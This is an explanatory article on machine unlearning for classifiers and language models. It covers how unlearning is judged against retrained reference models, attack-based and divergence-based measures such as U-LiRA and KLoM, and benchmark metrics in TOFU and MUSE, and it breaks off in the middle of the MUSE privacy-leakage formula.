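# Retraining from scratch as the reference for language model unlearning, and whether filtered pretraining can replace it

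## What is machine unlearning, and why is it judged against retraining?

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it. The obvious way to do this is to train a new model from scratch without those examples, and the classical definitions of unlearning use that retrained model as the standard of success. Retraining a large model costs too much to repeat for every removal request, so researchers look for cheaper procedures that produce a model hard to distinguish from a retrained one.

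A model here is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of error. For a language model, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. It is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and 4.6 nats if it was one in a hundred. Pretraining is the long initial training run, which starts from random weights and uses a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training of the same model on a smaller dataset.

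Unlearning starts with the original model, which was trained on all the data. The forget set is the part of the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest. An unlearning method turns the original model into the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from random weights with the same procedure as the original, but only on the retain set. Researchers usually use it as the reference, the model they compare the unlearned model against.

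The relearning test shows why a reference is useful. A researcher fine-tunes the unlearned model on the removed material and records how fast the loss on it falls. That speed means little without a comparison. If a model that never saw the material needs many more steps to reach the same loss, some trace of the material was still in the unlearned model's weights. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) cites work in which a small amount of extra fine-tuning brought back information that earlier evaluations had counted as forgotten.

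### Deletion requests

The first motive for machine unlearning was legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, which Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) list among the field's legal foundations in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an e-mail that one of them received from UK Biobank, a genetic and medical database with half a million participants. It said that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted anyone to use their data. Researchers had by then trained thousands of classifiers on the database. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) point out in *Descent-to-Delete* that deleting a record from a database may keep it out of future models but does not change existing ones.

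Neel and colleagues credit Cao and Yang (2015) with the term "machine unlearning". According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang's method has the algorithm learn from a small number of sums over the training data instead of from the data directly. For example, a spam filter might need only the counts of each word in spam and in ordinary mail. To delete a message, the owner subtracts its words from the counts and recomputes the filter, which gives the same result as training without that message. The method suits algorithms whose sums are fixed in advance. Neural network training does not meet this condition, because each update depends on the weights produced by all the earlier ones.

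Training a neural network also involves chance. It begins from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data end in different weights, and there is no single retrained model to match. Ginart and colleagues gave the first definition of deletion that accounts for this randomness. Under their definition, a deletion procedure must return a model with the same probability distribution as $A(D_{-i})$ for every dataset $D$ and every example $i$, where $A$ is the training algorithm and $D_{-i}$ is the dataset without example $i$. Every learning algorithm has such a procedure, because $A$ can be run again on $D_{-i}$, so the difficulty is entirely in the amount of computation required.

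Their own solution was for k-means, which sorts data points into clusters around computed centres. One of their two algorithms rounds each centre to a point on a grid. Removing one data point from a large cluster barely moves the average, so the rounded centre usually stays where it was. The algorithm uses saved records to check whether the rounded centre would have moved, and retrains only if it would. Most deletions therefore leave the centres unchanged, which is correct because retraining would not have moved them either. Across six datasets, the two algorithms made deletion on average more than 100 times more efficient than the standard k-means method, with clusters of similar quality.

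### Exact and approximate unlearning

Equality of the two distributions is exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning asks only that they be close, and the most common way to say how close comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can reveal about any one person's record. Let $S$ be the forget set, $U$ the unlearning method and $R$ any set of possible models. The method achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every choice of $R$,

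$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

One can read $R$ as any property that a sceptic might test for, such as "the loss on the forget set is below 0.1". Suppose 10% of retrained models have the property. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, between about 9% and 11% of unlearned models must have it. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 20, so the share could be anything from half a percent to just over 95%, which is a very weak guarantee. (The upper limit comes from the models without the property. Since 90% of retrained models lack it, the share of unlearned models that lack it must be at least a twentieth of that, or about 4.5%.) The second number, $\delta$, allows for rare failures. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning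 Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) explains it as an upper bound on the probability that the $\varepsilon$ bound does not hold. Exact unlearning is the case where both numbers are zero.

The definition has several versions. Guo and colleagues wrote theirs for the removal of one example, Neel and colleagues wrote theirs for a sequence of additions and deletions, and Sekhari and colleagues published another in 2021. Neel and colleagues also distinguish a stricter requirement from a weaker one. The stricter one requires everything the model's owner stores to be indistinguishable from what retraining would produce. The weaker one requires this only of the published model, which is easier to achieve but means trusting the owner to keep the remaining files secret.

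Unlearned weights can be very close to the retrained ones and still show that the deleted data was used in training, so closeness is not a sufficient test. Guo and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear model and a dataset in which each training example affects only its own weight. A weight moves away from zero only if its example was present. If an unlearning method shrinks the fifth weight to 0.01, the result is very close to the retrained model, where that weight is exactly zero, but anyone who inspects that weight can tell that the fifth example was in the data.

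Their method for linear models corrects the weights with one Newton step (an update that uses the curvature of the loss) and masks the small remaining error with random noise added to the loss during the original training. For least-squares regression, the error is zero, so no noise is needed. The proof requires a convex loss (one with a single lowest point), and the losses of deep neural networks are not convex. For these networks, researchers usually have to estimate from samples of models how close the two distributions are.

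### Why zero is the wrong score

The definitions compare the unlearned model with the model that training would have produced without the forget set. They do not require the unlearned model to fail on the forget set.

Suppose an image classifier was trained on 50,000 labelled photographs and its owner must delete 1,000 of them. The original model labels 990 of the 1,000 correctly, or 99%. A model retrained without them labels 900 correctly, or 90%, because the other 49,000 photographs include many similar ones. Unlearning should therefore lower accuracy on the deleted photographs, called the forget set, to 90%. A method that lowers it to 0% makes a large error, because it removes 900 correct answers that did not depend on those photographs. It also reveals which photographs somebody asked to delete, because the classifier recognises cats in general but fails on one particular batch of cat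 photographs.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) describe classical unlearning as removing only the additional knowledge a model gained from training on the forget set. They relate this to Feldman's (2020) memorisation score, the probability that a model labels an example correctly when the example was in its training data, minus the same probability when it was not. For the whole forget set above, the difference is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09, so unlearning should remove only those nine points.

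Mislabelled examples behave in the opposite way. Triantafillou and colleagues imagine a photograph of a cat that carries the label "chair". The original model may well have memorised the wrong label, while a retrained model would call the picture a cat. Measured against the label "chair", accuracy on a forget set of such pictures ought to fall from nearly 100% to nearly nothing. The right score therefore depends on what the forget set has in common with the rest of the data, and nobody can work it out from the forget set alone. (Matching the score is also only a minimum. A damaged model could reach 90% by failing on a different hundred photographs.)

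The same mistake can be made with language models. Yoon and colleagues discuss ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer. A retrained model may still answer partly correctly and so score above zero, whereas a model that refuses every question on the subject scores close to zero and has moved further from the retrained model. All of this concerns data deletion, the removal of a listed set of examples. In topic removal, the model should lose a subject whichever documents taught it, so retraining has to leave out more data.

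### Making retraining cheap

One way to meet the retraining standard is to arrange training so that retraining takes little compute. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes a scheme for this called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. SISA randomly divides the dataset into non-overlapping shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information shared between models. When the models are used, the final output is the majority answer.

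Within a shard, the model trains on the first slice of data, then on the first and second together, and so on. The owner saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. When a deletion request arrives, the owner finds the shard and slice that contain the example, goes back to the copy saved just before that slice was added, and retrains from there without the example. The other shards' models did not train on the example, so they stay as they are.

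With $S$ shards, one request requires retraining on about $1/S$ of the data. Slicing saves up to another third on average. The gain shrinks as requests accumulate, because they fall in different shards. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Eight requests handled together affect about 6.7 of the 20 shards on average, or a third of the data. With the saving from slicing, the expected speed-up is about 4.4 times. The paper reports 4.63 times for eight requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. On ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million images, 39 requests affect about 17 of the 20 shards, and the speed-up was only 1.36 times.

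Sharding also reduces accuracy. On Purchase and SVHN the loss was under 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and roughly 1,280 images in each, so a model that sees one shard in 20 has about 64 images per class. Starting from a pretrained model made the loss much smaller. When a network already trained on ImageNet was adapted to a smaller image dataset in ten shards, top-5 accuracy fell by less than one point. But then only the data used for the adaptation can be deleted with little retraining. Removing an image from the pretraining data would still mean pretraining again.

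*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classes SISA as an exact method, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to remove a whole class from an image classifier. SISA is exact relative to its own training procedure. After a deletion, the collection of models is distributed as if SISA had been run without the deleted example, not as if a single network had been trained on all the remaining data. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee also requires that deletion requests not depend on the models the owner has published. If people look at the published models before deciding whether to withdraw, their choices can reflect how the data was split into shards, and the remaining shards may then no longer look like a fresh random split.

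### What weights cannot prove

Bourtoule and colleagues noted in passing that two models trained on different datasets need not have different weights. Two of those colleagues, Hengrui Jia and Nicolas Papernot, later helped turn that remark into an objection in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021). Gradient descent, the standard training method, takes a small batch of examples at each step, computes for each one the direction in which the weights should move, and averages these directions. Different batches can have almost the same average. So for every step whose batch contained the example to delete, the model's owner can look for a batch without it that would have moved the weights in practically the same way. The paper calls this forging.

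A forged training record describes a complete run that never used the example but ends in the weights the owner already has. If "unlearned" means that the weights could have come from training without the example, the original model already meets the definition, and the owner does not need to change it. The owner could also falsely claim to have retrained and offer the forged record as proof.

To see how hard forging is, they trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. For a step that used a chosen digit, they drew many random batches from the other digits and kept the one whose update was closest to the real update. With batches of 1,000, the gap in the weights was about 10⁻⁶, and it stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew from only 1,000 digits. Larger batches made forging much easier, as their theory predicts, because averages over large batches vary less. They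 forged only sampled steps of small training runs and left language models to later work, so the experiment shows that forging is feasible at small scale but not how hard it would be on a large model.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm. An owner can only claim to have run a particular procedure, and an outside auditor must be able to check that claim. Thudi and colleagues suggest using verifiable computation, which would prove what data went into each step, but concede that this alone would not stop an owner from choosing forged batches. Auditors would also need rules about where the data came from.

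Thudi and colleagues say their result "invalidates all existing approximate approaches", which goes too far if it includes the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition. That definition compares the distributions of models produced by two procedures, each with a fixed way of drawing batches at random. Two procedures can produce the same weights on one run and still have different distributions. They also argue that an owner could skew the choice of batches until the distributions agree, but this changes the training procedure, which the definition holds fixed. A regulator who receives a file of weights from a company with a reason to cheat still cannot determine from the weights whether the deletion took place. But a researcher who trains both the original and the retrained models knows which data each of them saw, and can still use the retrained model as a reference for the original.

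## How is closeness to a retrained model measured?

Applying the classical standard takes more than one retrained model, because retraining can produce a different model each time. Suppose two retrained models give the correct label of a deleted photograph probabilities of 0.70 and 0.95, and the unlearned model gives it 0.80. The difference between the unlearned model and either retrained one could be a trace of the deleted photograph or ordinary variation between training runs. To find out which, a researcher retrains many times, makes many unlearned models, and measures how easily an observer can tell the two groups apart.

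Researchers usually compare models by their outputs rather than their weights, running the same example through every model and recording one number per model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, point out that many networks compute exactly the same function after their internal units are swapped, so two models can have very different weights and identical behaviour. If the weights satisfy the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition, these outputs do too, but the reverse does not hold. A method can match retraining on every output anyone checks and still leave traces in the weights that a relearning test would find.

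### Estimating epsilon from an attacker's mistakes

To estimate $\varepsilon$, researchers usually have an attacker look at a model's output on a forgotten example and guess whether the model was unlearned or retrained. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that the attacker calls retrained, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that the attacker calls unlearned.

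Now take the set $R$ in the definition to be all the models that the attacker calls retrained. A retrained model lands in $R$ with probability $1 - \text{FNR}$, and an unlearned one with probability FPR. The definition then requires $1 - \text{FNR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$, which puts a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. The models that the attacker calls unlearned give a second limit, with the two error rates exchanged. The estimate is the larger of the two:

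$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

With an FPR of 0.1, an FNR of 0.2 and $\delta = 0$, the two terms are $\ln 4.5 \approx 1.50$ and $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, so the estimate is 2.08. The attacker is 8 times as likely to say "retrained" for a retrained model (80%) as for an unlearned one (10%). If the attacker guesses by tossing a coin, both error rates are 0.5 and the estimate is $\ln 1 = 0$.

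A weak attacker makes many mistakes, which gives a small estimate $\hat{\varepsilon}$ even when the unlearning method is bad.

### The NeurIPS 2023 challenge

A 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, scored unlearning methods this way. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,121 teams took part. Entrants were given a network that estimates people's age group from photographs of their faces, and had to remove the influence of people who had asked to withdraw. The forget set was about 2% of the training data. Entrants submitted code without seeing the photographs, the models or the attacks, and each entry had to finish in roughly 20% of the time that retraining takes.

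The organisers trained 512 retrained models. They also ran each entry 512 times, always starting from the same original model. For each photograph in the forget set, scoring then went as follows:

1. Run the photograph through all 1,024 models and record the probability $p$ each gives to the correct age group, rescaled as $\ln(p/(1-p))$ so that the values form something closer to a bell curve.
2. Try many simple attackers on the two sets of 512 numbers. Some use one cut-off and assign everything above it to whichever group has the higher median. Others use two cut-offs and assign everything between them to the more sharply peaked group, which catches methods whose outputs have about the right average but too little spread.
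3. Compute $\hat{\varepsilon}$ for each attacker and keep the largest. An attacker who makes no mistakes at all gives an infinite $\hat{\varepsilon}$. If only one of the two error rates is zero, discard that attacker, on the assumption that the zero comes from having too few samples.
4. Convert $\hat{\varepsilon}$ into points, $2/2^{n}$, where $n$ is $\hat{\varepsilon}/0.5$ rounded down.

The estimate of 2.08 from the example gives $n = 4$ and so scores 0.125 points, while any estimate below 0.5 scores the full 2. The bins are numbered from 0 in the paper's formula but from 1 in its text. Numbering from 1 would halve every score without changing the order. The forgetting score is the average over all the photographs. It is then multiplied by two ratios to give the final score. Each ratio is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the retrained model's, one measured on the retain set and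 the other on test data, so an entry loses points if its unlearning damages the model's accuracy.

Most of the top entries first damaged the model and then repaired it. The entry with the best forgetting score, "Sebastian", reset the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitudes and then fine-tuned on the retain set. Its score also fell the most when accuracy was included. The organisers later compared seven leading entries with five established methods, and several of the entries did better on both forgetting and the final score. The paper acknowledges that this is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because entrants had spent the competition improving their results on the same metric. When the organisers applied the methods to a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some of the winners stayed ahead.

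The comparison also shows that average accuracy is a poor measure of closeness to a retrained model. Retrained models labelled 85.6% of the forget set correctly. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set left accuracy at 93.6% and had the lowest forgetting score, as one might expect. But several other methods had similar accuracy gaps from the retrained models and very different forgetting scores. Some photographs were also harder to forget than others, and for some the estimate was close to its maximum under all twelve methods tested.

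### A separate attacker for each example

Hayes and colleagues studied what goes wrong when the attacker ignores such differences between examples. Many unlearning papers had used a population attack, which applies one rule to every example, such as "a low loss means the model trained on it".

Suppose the forget set has two photographs. Retrained models give the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.6, while unlearned models give them 0.6 and 0.9. The averaged attack applies one rule to both photographs, so it gets a 0.6 and a 0.9 from each kind of model and can only guess which kind it is. An attacker who knows what retraining does to each photograph can tell the models apart every time. An unlearning method could therefore pass a test based on the averaged attack without matching retraining on either photograph.

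Hayes and colleagues built the stronger attacker, U-LiRA, by adapting LiRA, an existing attack that infers whether a model was trained on a given example. They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. About 128 of the models were therefore trained on any given image, and the rest were not. Each model could serve as a retrained model for the 25,000 images it wasn't trained on, which greatly reduced the amount of training needed. They then had each model unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models.

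They used half of these models to build the attack. For each image in the class, they took 128 models that had unlearned the image and 128 that had never trained on it, and fitted a bell curve to each group's rescaled probabilities. To attack one of the remaining models, they checked which curve made its output on the image more likely.

Before any unlearning, the averaged attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the averaged attack fell below 55%, close to the 50% of pure guessing, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the averaged attack were right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62% of the time. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the averaged attack, which takes less compute, may be good enough for choosing between methods, but it underestimates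 how much of the data's influence remains.

Some of the forgotten images became easier to identify after unlearning than before. Many images in the retain set, which nobody had asked to delete, also became easier to identify. With one method, the attack improved on nearly 70% of the retain set, probably because these methods train further on that data and fit it more closely.

U-LiRA can also underestimate what an attacker could do. It assumes that outputs follow bell curves, which would fit badly if an unlearning method produced outputs with two peaks, and a better attacker could then outperform it.

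*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates privacy (whether an outsider can discover that a sample was unlearned) from efficacy (whether the sample's influence is gone), which attack accuracy tends to mix. A method that makes a classifier fail on every deleted photograph can do well on efficacy but badly on privacy, because the failures reveal the deletion.

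### Measuring the distance directly

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, do without the attacker. For one input, they compute the margin, a number for how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others, in 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models. They then take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of margins and call the result KLoM, for KL divergence of margins. If $P(b)$ is the share of retrained models whose margin falls in range $b$, and $Q(b)$ is the same share for unlearned models, then

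$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_b P(b)\,\ln\frac{P(b)}{Q(b)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. As a simplified example with only two ranges of margin, suppose half the retrained models have a low margin and half a high one, while 90% of the unlearned models have a low margin and 10% a high one. The divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. From the same figures, an attacker who treats a high margin as a sign of a retrained model would get an $\hat{\varepsilon}$ of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. Epsilon depends on the most revealing outcome, while the KL divergence averages over all outcomes.

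KLoM also detects a failure that U-LiRA can miss. If an unlearning method made the model guess at random, an attacker comparing its outputs on forgotten and unseen images could not tell the two groups apart. Retrained models do not guess at random, so KLoM would be large. Georgiev and colleagues compute KLoM on forgotten images, and also on retained and new images to check that the method did no damage there.

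They also observe that the reference could be any distribution of useful models that does not depend on the forget set, including models trained by a different algorithm, instead of the retrained model. A filtered model could qualify under this looser rule. A non-zero KLoM would then be harder to interpret, since part of it may come from the different training procedure rather than the forget set. Their experiments use ordinary retrained models.

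### Predicting what a retrained model would output

Many unlearning methods raise the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set to limit the damage. They should stop when the loss on each example reaches the level a retrained model would have, but nobody knows that level, and different examples reach it at different times. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. Hayes and colleagues had shown that the problem is hard to work around even when the targets are known. They measured the average loss of retrained models on each of 100 random strings and dropped a string from the unlearning batches once it reached its target. Many strings still moved past their targets because unlearning the others affected them too, and U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%.

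Georgiev and colleagues did much better by training towards the targets directly. They first assumed that the retrained model's outputs were available and fine-tuned the original model to reproduce them on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. The fine-tuned model came close to the retrained models on all three groups of images, using less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. So, at least for these image classifiers, a model close to the original behaves nearly like the retrained one, and training can find it quickly given the right targets.

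The next step was to predict the targets without retraining on the retain set. They used datamodels, a form of data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects a model's outputs. To build them, one trains many models on random subsets of the data and then fits a linear formula that predicts the output on an input $x$ from which examples were in the subset. The formula has one coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ for each training example $i$. The predicted output after removing the forget set $S$ is

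$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i(x)$$

where $f_x(\theta)$ is the original model's output. If the original margin on a photograph is 4.0 and the three deleted examples have coefficients of 1.5, 0.4 and −0.1, the prediction is 4.0 − 1.8 = 2.2.

A photograph's coefficient on its own output is its memorisation score, Feldman's measure from the discussion of accuracy on deleted photographs. When the forget set was random, these scores alone predicted the retrained model's outputs about as well as the full formula. They did worse when the forget set contained related examples, because training on one image also helps the model on similar ones, so removing them together has a larger effect than removing one alone.

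Fine-tuning on the predicted outputs worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on the real ones. It also beat every earlier gradient-based method in the comparison, several of which scored worse overall than the original model. The remaining errors were largest on some of the retained images.

The compute reported for this method leaves out estimating the datamodels, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time computation to be spread over many deletion requests. On CIFAR-10 they tried between 1,000 and 40,000 training runs for this step, with diminishing gains in KLoM towards the upper end. An approximate estimator called TRAK needed about a thousandth of the compute, and its results were worse but still beat the earlier methods. An owner with only one forget set to remove would use far less compute by retraining once than by doing 1,000 training runs to estimate datamodels.

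### From image classifiers to language models

Nearly all these results date from before 2025 and come from small image classifiers. Georgiev and colleagues leave language modelling to future work and expect it to be computationally demanding, because their method requires a prediction for every class. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, compared with the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

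Hayes and colleagues also tested one language model, Google's PaLM 2 S. They fine-tuned 20 copies on 1,000 examples of good answers, and another 20 on the same examples plus 300 they had written for the purpose: random strings, invented private details such as salaries, and false answers to simple questions. They then used two simple methods to unlearn one type of added example at a time. For the private details and false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% throughout unlearning, while the averaged attack again made forgetting look more successful. For the random strings, one of the methods worked best after two passes over the data. After that, the strings became easy to identify again because the unlearning had gone too far.

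All 40 models started from the same pretrained weights, so the reference was fine-tuned rather than retrained from scratch. The experiment tests whether unlearning can undo brief fine-tuning on 300 memorised examples. It does not cover the harder case of removing material that a model learned from many documents during pretraining.

### How many retrained models does it take?

With 512 models, the smallest measurable error rate above zero is 1/512. Under the challenge's rules, this limits a finite $\hat{\varepsilon}$ to about $\ln 511$, or 6.2. With 20 models on each side, the limit is $\ln 19$, about 2.9, and with five it is $\ln 4$, about 1.4. A small group of retrained models can therefore be used to detect a bad unlearning method, but not to measure how bad it is.

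Repeating the measurement to get error bars multiplies the compute needed. Triantafillou and colleagues used 1,024 models of each kind and 20 repeats, with new models for each repeat. They then tested designs that need less compute. Reusing one set of 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models for all 20 repeats gave similar scores and the same ranking. When every unlearning run started from the same original model, as in the competition, a method that added no noise of its own scored too low.

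| Procedure | Models that never trained on the forgotten data | Other training runs |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS challenge, as run | 512 | 1 original model |
| NeurIPS challenge, full version in the report | 20,480 | 20,480 original models |
| Hayes and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | about 128 for each image | about 128 that did train on it |
| Hayes and colleagues, PaLM 2 S | 20, fine-tuned only | 20, fine-tuned only |
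| Georgiev and colleagues, KLoM | 100 for each forget set | original models to unlearn |
| Georgiev and colleagues, datamodels on CIFAR-10 | none in particular | 1,000 to 40,000 models on random subsets |

Triantafillou and colleagues concede that if an evaluation takes much more compute than retraining, it defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning. A model owner could test a method once and trust it on later requests, but only with good evidence that its performance carries over to new forget sets and new data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, retrained just five image classifiers per setting, and only to check a test meant to work without retrained models. Language model studies rarely use even that many. The statistical test in TOFU, a widely used benchmark, compares one unlearned model with one model that never trained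 on the forget set, and both share the same pretraining.

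## What do language model papers compare against instead?

Language model papers rarely retrain from scratch because pretraining takes too much computation. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic operations in a training run at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. About two operations per weight go into predicting a token, and about four more into working out how each weight should change. For a model with 6.9 billion weights and a corpus of 550 billion tokens, this gives

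$$6 \times 6.9 \times 10^{9} \times 5.5 \times 10^{11} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

Fine-tuning the same model on 5 million tokens takes about $2.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations, so pretraining takes 110,000 times as many. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, the fine-tuning would take three and a half minutes and the pretraining almost nine months.

That is the compute needed for one retrained model. Training 512 of them, as the organisers of the NeurIPS challenge did with small image networks, would take about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Each deletion request also needs its own retrained model, because a model trained without Alice's posts still learned from Bob's. Outsiders often cannot retrain at all because they have no access to the training data, as Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*.

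Most researchers therefore use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with rules for scoring the answers. Some questions concern what the model should forget and others what it should keep. Thaker and colleagues looked at 72 papers from 2024 in a public list of unlearning research and found this design in 82% of them. Almost half used one of five benchmarks, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. These benchmarks differ considerably in what they compare the unlearned model with, and some have no reference model.

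### TOFU

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama-2-7B or the smaller Phi-1.5, for five passes over all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make this model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

TOFU's reference is the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Maini and colleagues call it a retain model, and they say they avoid "retrained" because that word meant training from scratch in the NeurIPS challenge. Later papers describe the reference less precisely. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) calls it a "gold-standard model retrained exclusively on retained data", and *TULIP* (2026) calls it an oracle model. Neither description indicates that the reference had the same pretraining as the model under test.

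To compare an unlearned model with the retain model, TOFU uses a number called the truth ratio. For a question $q$, let $\tilde{a}$ be a paraphrase of the correct answer and $\mathcal{A}$ a set of five wrong answers with similar wording. Then

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. One question asks what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong ones is romance. Suppose a model gives a ten-token version of the right answer a probability of 0.006. The tenth root of that is 0.6. If the wrong answers average 0.15 on the same scale, the truth ratio is 0.25. A model that has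 never read about Montenegro might give right and wrong answers 0.3 each, for a ratio of 1. (Despite its name, the truth ratio is low when the model knows the truth.) The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact sentence in the training data, and a model could lose the sentence while keeping the fact.

Each model then has one truth ratio per forgotten question, and TOFU applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the two lists. For every possible value, the test takes the share of each list that lies below it, and its statistic $D$ is the largest difference between the two shares. The p-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. TOFU calls the p-value forget quality, and a high one counts as good forgetting. With $n$ questions in each list, the formula in the paper's appendix reduces to

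$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

The number of questions therefore affects the score as much as the size of the difference does. The 10% split has 400 forgotten questions, and a difference of 0.1 gives a p-value of about 0.04. The 1% split has only 40, so the difference would have to exceed 0.3 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. A high forget quality on the smallest split may mean only that the test had too little data to find a difference.

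A second difficulty is that two models can both lack the forget set and still differ on it because of the rest of their training. One of the paper's own checks shows this. Maini and colleagues compared the three retain models with the pretrained model, which had not been trained on any of the invented authors. The p-values in their table are 0.0031 for the 10% split, 0.0297 for 5% and 0.165 for 1%, so the difference is significant on two of the three splits at the usual threshold of 0.05, although they report that the test found no significant difference. Working back through the formula gives differences of about 0.13, 0.15 and 0.25. The largest is not significant because it is based on only 40 questions. The most likely reason for the differences is that fine-tuning on 180 or more invented authors teaches a model how answers about invented authors usually read, which changes its probabilities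 for the authors it was not trained on.

A model can also pass the test by accident. If it is so damaged that it produces gibberish, it may assign equally low probability to right and wrong answers, and so have truth ratios like the retain model's. Maini and colleagues point this out, and they pair forget quality with a second score for how well the model still answers other questions. None of the four simple unlearning methods they tried did well on both scores. On the 1% split, forget quality with Llama-2-7B never rose above 0.01. On the larger splits, some runs had high forget quality, but the models had become useless. Forget quality also depends on how the answers are worded. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that it changes significantly when calculated with the original answers instead of paraphrases.

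### MUSE

TOFU's text is short and artificial. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real documents, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter books in the other. It scores unlearning on six criteria. The model should not reproduce forgotten text word for word, answer questions about it, or show any sign that it was in the training data. The model should also stay useful on retained material, and the method should handle larger forget sets and several removal requests in a row.

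MUSE also uses a fine-tuned model as its reference, although it calls that model "retrain". The original model and the reference start from the same pretrained model. The original is fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets together, and the reference on the retain set alone. For the news articles, Lee and colleagues chose Llama-2 7B, which was released before the BBC published them. For the books, they chose a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data did not include the Harry Potter books.

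It matters most for the third criterion, privacy leakage. Lee and colleagues run a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether a passage was in its training data. They compare forgotten passages with held-out passages that no model trained on, and summarise the attack with the AUC, here the chance that a random forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out one. An AUC near 0 means the model still recognises the forgotten text. An AUC near 1 means the forgotten text looks stranger than text the model has never seen, which also gives the deletion away. The score is

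$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

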